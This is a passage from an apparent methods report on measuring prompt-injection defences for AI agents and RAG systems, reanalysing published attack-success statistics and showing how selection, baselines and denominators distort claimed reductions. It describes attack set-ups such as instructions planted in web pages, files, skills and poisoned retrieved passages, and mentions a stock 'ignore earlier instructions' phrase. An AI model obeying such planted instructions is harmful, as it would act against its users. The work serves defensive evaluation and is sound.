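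The two rates alone aren't enough to calculate any of this, because they don't give b and c. Hirji and Fagerland show that b and c can be recovered if the p-value from McNemar's test is also known. In one of their examples, a hospital study matched 60 patients with severe sepsis and a fungal infection to 60 with sepsis alone. The death rates were 70% and 50%, with a p-value of 0.023. The rates give 42 and 30 deaths, so the two kinds of changed pair differ by 12. The p-value corresponds to z = 2.27, and since z is the difference divided by the square root of the total number of changed pairs, that total is (12 / 2.27)², or about 28. The two counts must therefore be 20 and 8. The same method works for a defence if the developer reports the number of cases, both rates, and an uncorrected p-value with about two significant digits.

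Even in medicine, where the methods for paired data are old, researchers often pair their subjects and then ignore the pairing in their analysis. Hirji and Fagerland found that only 9 of 20 recent studies described as matched reported a correctly calculated confidence interval.

### Counting only the attacks that worked

Testers who run a defence only on attacks that worked without it discard the bottom row of the paired table. The baseline ASR is then (a + b) / (a + b), which is 100% regardless of the system or the attacks. The defended ASR is a / (a + b), so the apparent reduction is b / (a + b).

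In the example, selecting only the 40 successes measures the prevention-only share. This turns an RRR of 75% into an apparent 85% because it leaves out the 4 introduced successes. For the harmful defence above, which raised the ASR from 20% to 30%, the same procedure gives an apparent reduction of 75%.

In *InceptionRAG*, which selected its cases this way, the "bypass rate" is the fraction of successful attacks that still succeed once a safety filter is on, or a / (a + b). The filters remove suspicious documents from those the system retrieved, and the model answers from the rest. A filter could make a failed attack succeed, for instance by removing a harmless document that contained the correct answer, but the bypass rate would not count that success.

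The paper also gives ordinary ASRs for the same filters, so its bypass rates can be checked against them. On one set of search questions, a filter called AVFilter lowered the ASR from 88.0% to 72.3%, an RRR of 17.8%. The bypass rate was 90.4%, so the prevention-only share was 9.6%. In a single paired table, the prevention-only share can't be smaller than the RRR, because it equals the RRR plus c / (a + b). The two ASRs and the bypass rate therefore can't all describe the same runs. If they did, attacks that succeeded both with and without the filter would make up 90.4% of 88.0%, or 79.6% of all the questions, which is more than the 72.3% that succeeded in total with the filter.

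For the paper's own attack, the same contradiction appears in 6 of the 15 combinations of dataset and filter. In another 4, the figures agree to within about a third of a percentage point. In the remaining 5, the defended ASR is higher than the surviving attacks could account for. For example, with the RAGForensics filter on a set of web searches, survivors make up 46.9% of the questions, but the defended ASR is 54.0%. Introduced successes could explain that gap. Separate runs or a different sample of questions could also explain it, as well as the contradictions. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

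Bypass rates are also awkward for comparing attacks, since each attack has its own denominator. With one filter on the web searches, the paper's new attack succeeded on 42.3% of the questions and an older attack on 25.0%, yet the older attack had the higher bypass rate, at 61.0% against 52.1%. Without the filter, the older attack had worked on only 41.0% of the questions, compared with 83.3% for the new one.

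### Regression to the mean

Selecting only cases where the attack succeeded has a second problem, which would remain even if defences never caused new attacks to succeed. A model's answers vary, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. Some of the selected attacks succeeded by luck, and some of those will fail when run again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

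Suppose a case succeeds with probability p on any run, independently of its other runs, and p differs from case to case. The chance that a randomly drawn case succeeds on the first run is the average of p, written E[p]. The chance that it succeeds on the first run and again on the second is the average of p × p, or E[p²]. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a case selected for one success will succeed again:

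Repeat success rate = E[p²] / E[p]

This equals 100% only if every case either always succeeds or always fails. It also equals E[p] + Var(p) / E[p], so selected cases succeed more often than average, and the gap grows as success rates vary more between cases.

Take 100 cases with p = 0.6 and 900 with p = 0.02. On the first run the testers can expect 60 successes from the first group and 18 from the second, or 78 in all. They keep those 78 and run them again with a defence that does nothing. The 60 give 36 successes and the 18 give 0.36, so

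Repeat success rate = 36.36 / 78 = 46.6%

The useless defence appears to cut the ASR from 100% to about 47%, a reduction of 53%.

Running all 1,000 cases twice would have avoided this. The second run loses about 41.6 of the first run's successes but gains the same number from cases that failed the first time, so b and c are equal, the RRR is zero, and McNemar's test shows no effect. When results vary between runs, some "prevented" and "introduced" successes are cases that would have changed without the defence. These chance changes cancel on average in a full paired comparison, but not when only first-run successes are retested, because that leaves out the gains.

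The size of the distortion depends on how p is spread across cases. Wang found that success rates across test questions fit a beta distribution well, with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the average. For that distribution, E[p²] / E[p] = (1 + m) / 2. If attack success rates followed it too, a useless defence would appear to remove 49% of successes at a baseline of 2%, 40% at a baseline of 20%, and only 6% at *InceptionRAG*'s baseline of 88%. *InceptionRAG* also ran its models at temperature zero, which makes answers as repeatable as possible, so regression to the mean is probably a minor issue for its bypass rates. It would be a major issue for a well-defended model at ordinary settings, where successes are rare and answers vary more.

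Selecting attacks on the best of several tries distorts the measured effect more than selecting on a single try. An attack with a 5% chance of working per try has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 tries. If testers select such attacks because they worked at least once, then try each one only once against the defended system, a defence that does nothing will appear to stop 95% of them.

### Removing the distortion

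The easiest fix is to measure a new baseline. After choosing the cases, the testers run them again both without and with the defence, and leave the run they used for selection out of both rates. In the example, the 78 selected cases would give about 36 successes in each condition, and the apparent effect would disappear. The pikit experiment, which screened cases and then ran new baselines, is close to this design.

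A fresh baseline corrects the comparison, but the result still describes only the selected cases. Suppose a defence halves the success rate in the high-risk group, from 60% to 30%, and does nothing for the other 900 cases. The expected results under three designs are

| Cases and baseline | Baseline successes | Defended successes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 78 | 48 | 38.5% |
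| The 78 selected cases, with the selection run as baseline | 78 | 18.4 | 76.5% |
| The 78 selected cases, with a fresh baseline run | 36.4 | 18.4 | 49.5% |

The fresh baseline removes most of the exaggeration. The remaining gap between 49.5% and 38.5% comes from the mix of cases, because high-risk cases make up a tenth of the full set but about three-quarters of the selected set.

If the testers keep only cases that succeed in three out of three runs, they exclude almost all of the 900 low-risk cases. But the selected cases still succeed only 60% of the time on the next run, so a baseline of 100% would be as wrong as before. Repeated runs are more useful for estimating how often each case succeeds in each condition. This reduces the noise between runs, and whether a case is counted doesn't depend on a single trial.

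Testers can also use one batch of attacks to find which types work well, then measure the defence on new attacks of those types, with new runs in both conditions. A type that looked dangerous only through luck will then show its ordinary success rate in the baseline as well as in the defended runs. This method suits claims about a kind of attack, because the result excludes the examples used for selection.

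None of these designs finds introduced successes among the cases that selection excluded. Running the defence on everything would, and if that costs too much, a random sample of the failures is a reasonable substitute. In the 200-case example, the testers could run the defence on all 40 baseline successes and on 40 of the 160 failures. Each introduced success in the sample would stand for four in the full set. The estimate of c would be imprecise, but it would be an estimate, whereas the bypass rate in effect assumes that c is zero. The sample also corrects for regression to the mean, since it picks up the chance gains that offset the chance losses. (A later section covers experiments that counted introduced successes, and the related problem of excluding cases after a run.)

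### When to condition on success

Sometimes the selected cases are the ones people care about. A company that has collected 50 attacks known to work on its product, and has written a patch for them, wants to know how many still work. Including attacks that never worked would only obscure the answer. The conditional rate also suits an attacker who already has a working attack and wonders whether it will survive a new filter.

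The company should still run the 50 attacks against the unpatched system on the day of the test. Some may have succeeded only by chance when first recorded, and others may have stopped working because of an unrelated update. If only 30 of the 50 now work without the patch and 6 work with it, the patch has cut successes by 80%. Comparing the 6 with the original 50 would give 88%. The company also needs to test attacks that used to fail separately if there is any chance that the patch made some of them work.

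That check is unnecessary for some defences. A filter that only blocks answers the model has already written can't turn a failed attack into a successful one. If testers apply it to the stored answers from the baseline run, both conditions use the same answers. Then c is zero by design, regression to the mean can't occur, and b / (a + b) equals the RRR for the full test set, so testers can save work by running the filter on the successful attacks alone. This shortcut is unsafe if the defence changes what the model reads or prompts it to answer again, because the model may then produce a harmful answer that it didn't produce before.

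## A matched test of nine defences on a coding agent

Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published two linked studies of indirect prompt injection in August and September 2026. The August study measured how often attacks worked on an agent with no added defence. The September study, the pikit experiment, tested nine defences on a different agent and reported the 71.8% reduction mentioned earlier. Because the test was matched, a change in the mix of cases cannot explain that reduction, but the published table omits the counts needed for a paired analysis.

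### 14,560 runs without a defence

In the August study, *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework that lets a language model read outside content and use tools. They ran it with deepseek-v4-flash. Tencent Zhuque Lab confirms in its own summary, *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026), that the testers switched on no extra protection.

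In each run, the agent received an ordinary request, such as summarising a web page, and read material in which the testers had planted an instruction. Simulated tools for sensitive actions, such as sending email or transferring money, recorded what the agent tried to do. The testers used every combination of 16 channels (kinds of content, from calendar entries to the reusable instruction packages called skills), two modes (text and file) and 35 attack goals. They ran each of the resulting 1,120 cases with 13 wordings of the attack.

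A rule-based judge compared the recorded actions and answers with fixed criteria and found 819 full successes (5.6%). A second judge, a language model that read the whole record of each run, found 772 (5.3%). The rates are very different for other subsets of the same data.

| Runs counted | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All 14,560 | Rules | 5.6% |
| All 14,560 | Model | 5.3% |
| All 14,560, with partial successes included | Model | 12.6% |
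| Hidden Unicode, as a file | Rules | 25.5% |
| Hidden Unicode, as text | Rules | 0.0% |
| Goals that need only an output | Model | 35.7% |
| Goals that need an action | Model | 2.5% |

Hidden Unicode is text that a human reader can't see. Of 455 attacks that used it, 116 worked when the testers built real files and extracted the contents, but none worked when they supplied a plain-text version instead.

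Files also had a higher ASR than text only when the hidden Unicode channel was included. Across all channels, the ASR was 6.2% for files and 5.1% for text. The per-channel percentages convert back to 449 successes in files and 370 in text, which add up to the published 819. Without hidden Unicode, the ASR was 4.9% for files and 5.4% for text. Ying and colleagues caution that some channels work better as text.

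The split between output and action matters more for judging harm. Three of the 35 goals asked only that the agent's answer give a marker phrase chosen by the testers. The other 32 required a sensitive action with the right details, such as an email to a particular address. Since every goal had the same number of runs, weighting the two rates by the number of goals recovers the overall figure:

(3 × 35.7% + 32 × 2.5%) / 35 = 5.3%

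The overall rate is much closer to the rate for actions because 32 of the 35 goals were actions. But the published percentages imply about 445 successes on the three output goals and about 327 on the action goals, so 58% of the successes came from less than 9% of the runs. A defence that only stopped the agent from printing marker phrases could therefore cut the overall ASR by as much as 58% without preventing any harmful actions. This is a good reason to report the two rates separately, as the study recommends.

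### Nine defences, tested singly

The September experiment used pi, a coding agent that Real Python's *Pi* describes as open source and deliberately minimal. By default, pi gives its model four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running shell commands. The researchers didn't name the model they used.

They chose nine combinations of attack and delivery route that they considered high-risk, and used 35 payloads (planted instructions) with each, for 315 cases. They then tested nine defences that work on the prompt, one at a time, and matched each defended run to an undefended run of the same case. The two best defences were one that warns the model with examples and one that sets an order of priority among instructions. The team also tried three detectors on stored content. Every alert the detectors raised was correct, but they missed many attacks. The 71.8% doesn't include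 these detectors.

Pooled over the nine defences, the ASR fell from 6.00% to 1.69%. The paper does not print the counts given below; they are reconstructed from its rounded rates. In a comparison of about 315 pairs, one success changes the rate by about a third of a percentage point. This is larger than the rounding error, so each rate matches only one whole number of successes.

| Comparison | Pairs | Baseline successes | Defended successes | RRR |
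|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest defence | about 315 | 19 | 10 | 47% |
| Strongest defence | about 315 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| All nine, pooled | 2,832 | about 170 | about 48 | 71.8% |

Nine defences on 315 cases should give 2,835 pairs, but the paper's rows sum to 2,832. The other three may be missing because pikit drops runs that time out or end in an error. The paper gives a pooled total of 2,817, which looks like a slip, because 48 successes in 2,832 matches the reported 1.69%, while 47 in 2,817 would be 1.67% and 48 would be 1.70%. The difference has no practical effect on the RRR, but it makes it harder to know which runs the pooled rates include.

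The 71.8% is close to a plain average of the nine defences' RRRs, because each defence had about the same number of baseline successes. It is roughly the reduction a developer could expect on these cases after picking one of the nine at random. But developers don't usually pick at random, and the expected reduction ranges from about 47% for the weakest defence to about 95% for the strongest.

It also isn't the effect of running all nine together, which the experiment didn't test. Defences could overlap by stopping the same attacks, or they could interfere with each other. These 315 cases would be a poor test of how they combine, because the strongest defence alone leaves only one successful attack for the other eight to prevent.

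### Nineteen successes, counted nine times

The nine comparisons use the same undefended runs, so the baseline's 170 successes come from only about 19 successful attacks, each counted up to nine times.

Reusing a baseline is a sensible way to save runs and doesn't bias the comparison. But the 2,832 pairs aren't independent, because chance variation in the undefended runs shifts all nine results in the same direction. A margin of error that treats the pairs as independent would therefore be wrong. If another round of undefended runs had produced 15 successes instead of 19, with the defended results unchanged, the pooled RRR would be 64% and the weakest defence's would be 33%. With 23 successes, they would be 77% and 57%. Testing a tenth defence against the same baseline wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

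The defended successes may also overlap. The weakest defence let through 10 attacks, so the 48 defended successes involve between 10 and 48 different cases. If the same few attacks got past most of the defences, the evidence about how well the defences work comes from even fewer cases than the pooled count suggests. The saved records of the individual runs would show how much the successes overlap, and would also allow an interval that treats each case as one unit.

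### The missing counts

Whether the weakest defence works at all depends on how many successes it prevented and how many it introduced, and the table gives neither number. The fall from 19 successes to 10 shows only that it prevented nine more than it introduced. It could have prevented 9 and introduced none or, at the other extreme, prevented all 19 and introduced 10 new ones.

McNemar's test, which uses only the cases whose outcome changed, gives different results across that range. The table shows both the exact and mid-p versions.

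| Prevented | Introduced | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | 95% interval for the RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 19% to 66% |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 2% to 72% |
| 19 | 10 | 0.136 | 0.099 | −13% to 76% |

We therefore can't tell from the published rates whether there is good evidence for the weakest defence or hardly any. But the strongest defence has only one defended success, so it can have at most one introduced success, and the exact p-value is below 0.0001 whether it has one or none.

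The ranking of the defences is less certain than the effect of the best one. One extra success moves a defence's RRR by about 5 points, so defences that differ by one or two successes are effectively tied. Even the gap between the weakest and the strongest, 10 successes against 1 on the same cases, is not statistically significant after a deliberately cautious correction for having picked the most extreme of the 36 possible pairs. The exact p-value is between 0.004 and 0.012, and multiplying it by 36 gives at least 0.14.

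### How much changes when nothing changes

The pikit experiment has only one set of undefended runs, so it is unclear how many of the changed results are ordinary variation between runs. Other studies of agents have repeated their tests.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each combination of task and agent software four times without changing anything. Attacks succeeded in 46.0% of single runs, and in at least one of two runs 51.0% of the time. So in 5% of all cases, the attack failed on the first run and succeeded on the second. The reverse is equally likely, so two identical runs gave different results in about 10% of cases.

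The disagreement was larger in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), which tested whether agents could reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. Reproducing a flaw differs from a successful prompt injection, but the statistical problem is the same. Out of 100 cases, the agents succeeded on 56 in one round and 52 in the next, under identical settings. Eleven cases succeeded only in the first round and seven only in the second. If the second round had included a defence that had no effect, a paired table would have shown 11 prevented successes and 7 introduced ones.

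A study whose two conditions really differ can also give a rough idea of the variation between runs. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compared web agents on the same tasks with and without an attack, in 9,449 matched pairs. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent did the task properly without the attack and failed with it. In 5.5%, the reverse happened, which the paper treats as variation between runs. When a defence is tested, introduced successes are the unexpected result, and they combine this kind of variation with any real harm from the defence.

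Totals vary less between runs than results for single cases. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks that reach agents through skills, ran the same 60 cases three times. The overall ASR stayed fairly stable, but the number of successes changed in 14 of the 30 categories. Pikit's pooled reduction should likewise change less in a repeat than its ranking of nine defences.

These disagreement rates don't transfer directly to pikit, because only 6% of undefended attacks worked there, which left less room for results to change. As a rough guess, if pikit's cases followed the beta distribution that Wang found for exam questions, about 9 of the 19 successful attacks would fail on an undefended repeat, and about 9 that had failed would succeed. A defence that roughly halved each attack's chance of success would then produce about 14 prevented successes and 5 introduced ones. These counts match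 the middle row of the table above, where the exact test and the mid-p test give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

Running each case once more without a defence would have replaced this guess with a measurement. It would have added 315 runs to the existing total of about 3,150.

### Borrowing a baseline from the other study

The two studies come from the same lab, use 35 attack goals and appeared a month apart. A writer summarising them could easily pair the undefended rate from the August study with the defended rate from the September one. The table shows the result of this pairing and adds a control in which pikit's *undefended* rate of 6.00% replaces the defended rate.

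| Rate used as the baseline | Apparent reduction to 1.69%, with a defence | Apparent reduction to 6.00%, with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00%, pikit's own undefended runs | 71.8% | 0% |
| 5.6%, all DeepSeek Harness runs | 70% | −7% |
| 25.5%, hidden Unicode files in DeepSeek Harness | 93% | 76% |

With the 25.5% baseline, most of the apparent effect comes from switching from one study to the other. Someone could claim a 76% reduction without installing any defence. The two rates describe different agents running different models, and one covers only a single channel, which the testers chose after seeing that it had the highest rate.

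The error in using the 5.6% baseline is harder to notice because the resulting reduction is almost right. It is close only because attacks on a selected part of one test happened to succeed about as often as attacks on the whole of another. The separate rates for actions and outputs show that this coincidence can't be relied on. Comparing 1.69% with the 2.5% rate for action goals would give a 32% reduction, while comparing it with the 35.7% rate for output goals would give 95%.

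Checking whether a pooled RRR lies between the smallest and largest group RRRs doesn't catch the mistake either. The RRRs of the nine defences range from 47% to 95%, so both 70% and 93% pass the check. To find the mistake, the reader has to trace each rate to the runs it was calculated from.

### The choice of nine combinations

The paper says the nine combinations came from earlier screening but doesn't make clear how the screening worked. To interpret the result, a reader would need to know which agent and model the researchers used for screening, how many times they ran each combination, and what rate qualified as high-risk.

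The 6.00% baseline makes these questions more pressing because it is low for a set of high-risk attacks. In the DeepSeek Harness study, keeping only the three most successful of the 13 wordings would raise the ASR from 5.6% to about 13%. Perhaps pi and its unnamed model resist attacks better, or perhaps the screening used another system on which the same combinations worked more often. The nine combinations may also have looked dangerous partly by luck, in which case their rate would fall in the new runs through regression to the mean.

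That last possibility has little effect on the RRR as long as the researchers kept the screening runs out of the baseline, but it does limit what "high-risk" can mean. The result supports the claim that these prompt defences, on average, stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in nine chosen combinations on one agent. The same percentage may not hold for the full set of attacks that pikit can generate, because the defences may do better or worse on combinations that the screening left out.

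The distinction between outputs and actions may matter here too. If pikit's 35 payloads include three output-only goals, as the August study's did, then 27 of the 315 cases require the agent only to repeat a marker phrase. At the August rates, those 27 would account for more than half of the baseline successes. Much of the pooled 71.8% could then come from agents that stopped repeating phrases, and the action cases alone might have too few successes to measure any reduction.

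### From the matched runs to a working agent

A defence can also lower the ASR by making the agent less useful. One that made pi ignore every file it opened would prevent all of these attacks, but it would also prevent most useful work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore reports how often an agent completes its user's tasks, with and without an attack, alongside the ASR. The pikit table doesn't include task completion, so it can't show whether the defence that cut successes from 19 to 1 was also the most disruptive.

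Pi's minimal design may also affect the result. According to Real Python, its standing instructions and tool definitions come to fewer than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a warning of a few paragraphs is a large addition. The same warning could have less influence in an agent whose instructions run to many pages, though that would need testing.

Matching also requires the attack to stay the same when the defence is added. This is reasonable for an automated tool that sends the same text to everyone, but a person who sees an attack fail will usually try something else. In NIST's tests, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% after testers wrote new attacks for a particular model, which suggests how much adapting can matter. To measure this effect, testers would have to let attackers work separately on the defended and undefended agents, with the same budget for each,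 and match the attacks by goal instead of text.

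## Experiments with introduced failures and uncounted cases

The pikit table doesn't show how many attacks succeeded because of each defence. *Prevented is Not Protected* reports those counts for another kind of attack, using a method called Aligned RAG Evaluation.

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives the best matches to a language model, which answers from them. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can try to steer the answers. In the PoisonedRAG attack, the attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, called the target, and plants passages that assert the target. For a question about who plays the main character in *Hacksaw Ridge*, the right answer was Andrew Garfield and the target was Tom Hanks.

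The researchers saved four answers to every question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval with the defence off or on. The question, target, model and settings stayed the same across all four. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from more than one document, and 100 from Natural Questions, which are real web searches. The model, Llama-3-8B, answered from the top five passages. The researchers kept questions in the denominator even when the search returned none of the planted passages.

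### Twenty prevented and twenty introduced

The first scoring rule counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the target. The table gives results for HotpotQA, with 100 questions in each row.

| Defence | Poisoned passages per question | Successes, undefended | Successes, defended | Prevented | Introduced | RRR | Prevention-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 1 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 33% |
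| KeywordAgg | 1 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 0% | 25% |
| Warning prompt | 1 | 60 | 72 | 7 | 19 | −20% | 12% |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 96 | 32 | 65 | 1 | 67% | 68% |

TrustRAG removes suspicious passages and then asks the model to settle conflicts between the rest and what it already knows. KeywordAgg gets a separate answer from each passage and combines them. The warning prompt tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. (The researchers adapted TrustRAG and KeywordAgg from released code, so these results may not match the original systems.)

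TrustRAG's exact tie between prevented and introduced successes with one poisoned passage depends on the set-up. When the researchers changed how the search software encoded passages, TrustRAG prevented 21 successes in both new versions and introduced 10 in one and 12 in the other, so the RRR was 17% and 14% instead of zero. TrustRAG introduced successes in every version, but the number varied a lot even though the change had nothing to do with the defence.

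The number of poisoned passages can also reverse the ranking of defences. A detector that looks for an unusual gap between the passages' search scores stopped 59 of the 60 successes with one poisoned passage, but none of the 96 with five, because all the retrieved passages were then poisoned and none stood out. TrustRAG had no net effect with one poisoned passage but achieved a 67% reduction with five. When the detector raises an alarm, the system declines to answer. This can't introduce successes, so the detector's RRR and prevention-only share are both 98% with one poisoned passage and 0% with five.

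An early version of the test software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers, which would have made the defence look much more effective than it was. The target appeared in 23 of the shortened answers with one poisoned passage and 26 with five, compared with 60 and 91 of the full answers. Using the full answers lowered the measured reduction in attack success from 62% to 0% with one poisoned passage and from 73% to 5% with five.

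### What before-and-after rates leave out

*Prevented is Not Protected* argues that ASR reports only the attacks a defence prevents. The rate it criticises is the prevention-only share, and its criticism of that rate is correct. With one poisoned passage, TrustRAG shows a 33% reduction by this measure, even though as many answers contained the target as before.

The criticism doesn't apply to ordinary before-and-after rates on the full set. Both were 60%, which shows that TrustRAG made no net difference. The paper's first equation also gives the net effect, because it subtracts introduced successes from prevented ones.

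But the two 60% rates don't show that 40 answers changed. A defence that prevents 20 failures and introduces 20 others differs from one that does nothing, because its developers might be able to fix whatever causes the new failures while keeping the preventions. The rates also don't measure what happens without an attack. On clean HotpotQA passages, TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the target from 17 to 29, while KeywordAgg lowered it from 17 to 7.

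Subtracting the clean results from the poisoned ones can mislead. Without a defence, poisoning added 43 target answers (from 17 to 60). With TrustRAG, it added 31 (from 29 to 60). The measured effect of poisoning therefore fell by 28%, but only because the clean answers got worse. The paper warns against using this difference alone for this reason.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

An answer that says "one passage claims it was Tom Hanks, but this looks false" counts as a successful attack under the first rule because it contains the target. The researchers therefore read all 40 pairs of answers that changed when they added TrustRAG. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions, but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. TrustRAG's answers are long (a median of about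 170 words on a separate set of clean questions), which leaves more room to discuss a claim without endorsing it.

This audit covers only the changed pairs. The target also appeared in both answers to another 40 questions, and some of those defended answers may have mentioned it only to reject it. A judge model scored every answer and classified 35 as endorsing the target without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The net improvement is 24, compared with 10 in the audit, so much of the benefit probably lies in pairs that the first rule treated as unchanged.

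The judge was uncertain about 9 undefended answers and 10 defended ones. Leaving them out of the successes gives an RRR of 69%. The figure could be as low as 40% if only the uncertain defended answers were endorsements, or as high as 75% if only the uncertain undefended ones were. The size of the benefit is therefore unclear, but on this judge's other labels TrustRAG did reduce endorsements. (In a separate check of 100 answers, the judge agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement.)

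The warning prompt's result is worse under the better scoring rule. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The direction is the same under both rules in both datasets, so this is better evidence that a defence can cause harm than TrustRAG's 20 introduced failures, most of which were false alarms.

TrustRAG's downside for ordinary users is still unknown. The judge couldn't decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions were correct. A system that gives vague answers would also endorse fewer false answers.

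### A filter that worsened more answers than it improved

Website owners can write pages so that AI search tools are more likely to use them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) studied what happens when such pages contain false claims. For each of 247 search queries, they wrote two versions of one of five source pages, one that kept the facts and one that added a targeted falsehood. Three models then answered the queries from the sources.

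One of the defences was Granite Guardian, an IBM classifier that removed retrieved passages it classified as harmful. With Llama-4 as the answering model, results got worse for 74 queries and better for 57. The judge gave an attack full marks if the answer stated the false claim without hedging, and half marks if the answer hedged or also gave the truth. Whether the defence helped or hurt overall depends on how one counts these partial successes.

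| What counts as success | Undefended | With Granite Guardian | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial success | 181 of 247 | 161 of 247 | 11% |
| Half marks for partial success | 54.7% | 56.9% | −4% |
| Full success only | 89 of 247 | 120 of 247 | −35% |

The published counts also allow a paired table for the first row. Of the 74 queries that got worse, 29 had been safe before. The number of safe answers still rose from 66 to 86, so 49 answers must have become safe. Under the broadest definition, the filter's run therefore had 49 prevented successes and 29 introduced ones. Many answers that had been partly wrong also became fully wrong.

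Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter amplified attacks by removing honest passages that contradicted the false claim. Their block rates make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Granite Guardian removed 0.61% of roughly 2,780 passages in the attacked condition, or about 17. Those removals could have affected at most 17 queries, but 131 queries had a different outcome, so more than 100 of the changes must have another cause.

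Some of the 74 worse answers are probably due to ordinary variation between runs or in the judge's scores. A split of 74 to 57 isn't strong evidence of harm, with a p-value of about 0.14. But random variation alone shouldn't cut partial successes from 92 to 41, so something else may have differed between the two runs. A second undefended run would have helped to settle whether the filter caused the worse answers. Without one, the results establish only that these 74 answers were worse when the filter was on.

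### A 0.4% success rate from refusing almost everything

Another defence in the same experiment, NeMo Self-Check, has the answering model check whether the retrieved passages support its draft, and replaces unsupported drafts with a refusal. With Llama-4, the ASR fell from 54.7% to 0.4%, a reduction of about 99%. The defence blocked 98.4% of clean queries and 98.8% of attacked ones, and Llama-4's accuracy on clean queries fell from 82.4% to 1.8%.

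Zheng and colleagues saw the problem and left Llama-4 out of NeMo's average ASR. The average over the other two models was 51.1%, a 9.1% reduction from the same two models' baseline. Including Llama-4 would have given an average of 34.2% and a reduction of about 39%. They disclose the exclusion and use matching baselines, so the 9.1% is a fair result for two models.

The average accuracy loss, however, still includes Llama-4. NeMo's mean loss therefore appears as 29.6 percentage points, although it was only about 3.8 points for the other two models. Someone who read the two averages together would conclude that NeMo achieves a 9% reduction while losing nearly 30 points of accuracy, which isn't true of any set of models in the experiment. This is the mixed-scope mistake again, because the reduction and the accuracy loss are averaged over different sets of models.

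A defence can achieve a low ASR without refusing every query. The researchers' own filter, C-GEO Guard, reduced the ASR by 47.6% across all three models and left average accuracy on unattacked queries almost unchanged.

### Leaving out invalid answers

Unlike refusals, some answers can't be classified, so testers have to decide whether to include them in the denominator. *INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection, reported attack success rates with and without such answers for 30 agents on 1,054 test cases. ASR-all divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all outputs. ASR-valid divides it by the number of valid outputs, which excludes answers that are in the wrong format, have no real content, or just repeat the user's original tool call.

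The choice of denominator hardly mattered for GPT-4, because 98.8% of its outputs were valid. Its success rate was 23.6% of valid outputs and 23.3% of all outputs. For Llama2-13B, only 1.7% of outputs were valid, and the rates were 50.0% and 0.9%, which correspond to about 9 successes among 18 valid outputs and 1,054 outputs in total. Neither rate is much use for judging Llama2-13B's resistance, because the 50.0% rests on only 18 cases and the 0.9% counts the agent's failures to use its tools as resistance to the attack.

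The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Yi-34B looks much more vulnerable than GPT-4 by ASR-valid (60.7% against 23.6%) but slightly less vulnerable by ASR-all (20.1% against 23.3%). Zhan and colleagues preferred ASR-valid because they didn't want to count incompetence as resistance. That makes sense for comparing models, provided the invalid cases are otherwise like the valid ones.

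An attack can itself make outputs invalid. All of Llama2-13B's outputs were valid when there was no attack. A change in the share of valid outputs can also affect a comparison between two conditions. For Claude-2, adding a stock phrase telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions raised that share from 59.8% to 95.0% and made the attacks less successful. ASR-valid fell from 11.4% to 3.4%, a drop of 70%, while ASR-all fell from 6.8% to 3.2%, a drop of 53%. Part of the larger drop comes from counting different cases, because the phrase added hundreds of cases to the ASR-valid denominator.

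### Attacks that never reach the model

InjecAgent's test cases began just after the agent received the malicious text. In a full run, the agent must first reach that text. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) converted three existing tests of useful work into prompt-injection tests in *METAPI*. They recorded an agent doing ordinary tasks without a defence, chose places where it had read outside text, and put attacks there. When they ran the tasks again, the agent sometimes took a different route and never reached the attack.

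They therefore report two rates. Net ASR divides successes by all the planned attacks. Effective ASR first removes attacks that the records confirm never reached the agent. With S for successes, N for planned attacks and U for confirmed misses,

Net ASR = S / N

Effective ASR = S / (N − U)

The results below are for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. Every row has the same 48 planned attacks.

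| Defence | Successes | Attacks left after removing misses | Net ASR | Effective ASR | Net RRR | Effective RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 41 | 50.0% | 58.5% | | |
| Sandwiching | 10 | 36 | 20.8% | 27.8% | 58% | 53% |
| DRIFT | 11 | 41 | 22.9% | 26.8% | 54% | 54% |
| MELON | 17 | 38 | 35.4% | 44.7% | 29% | 24% |
| PromptArmor | 17 | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 29% | 39% |

Sandwiching repeats the user's task around everything the agent reads. DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance and checks them as it goes. MELON stops a run if the agent would have taken the same action without the user's request, and PromptArmor deletes text that looks like an attack.

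MELON and PromptArmor tie on net ASR, with 17 successful attacks each. PromptArmor looks better on effective ASR because none of the 48 attacks against it is a confirmed miss, compared with 10 of those against MELON. PromptArmor also had fewer misses than the undefended agent, whereas DRIFT had the same number, so DRIFT's reductions in net and effective ASR are equal.

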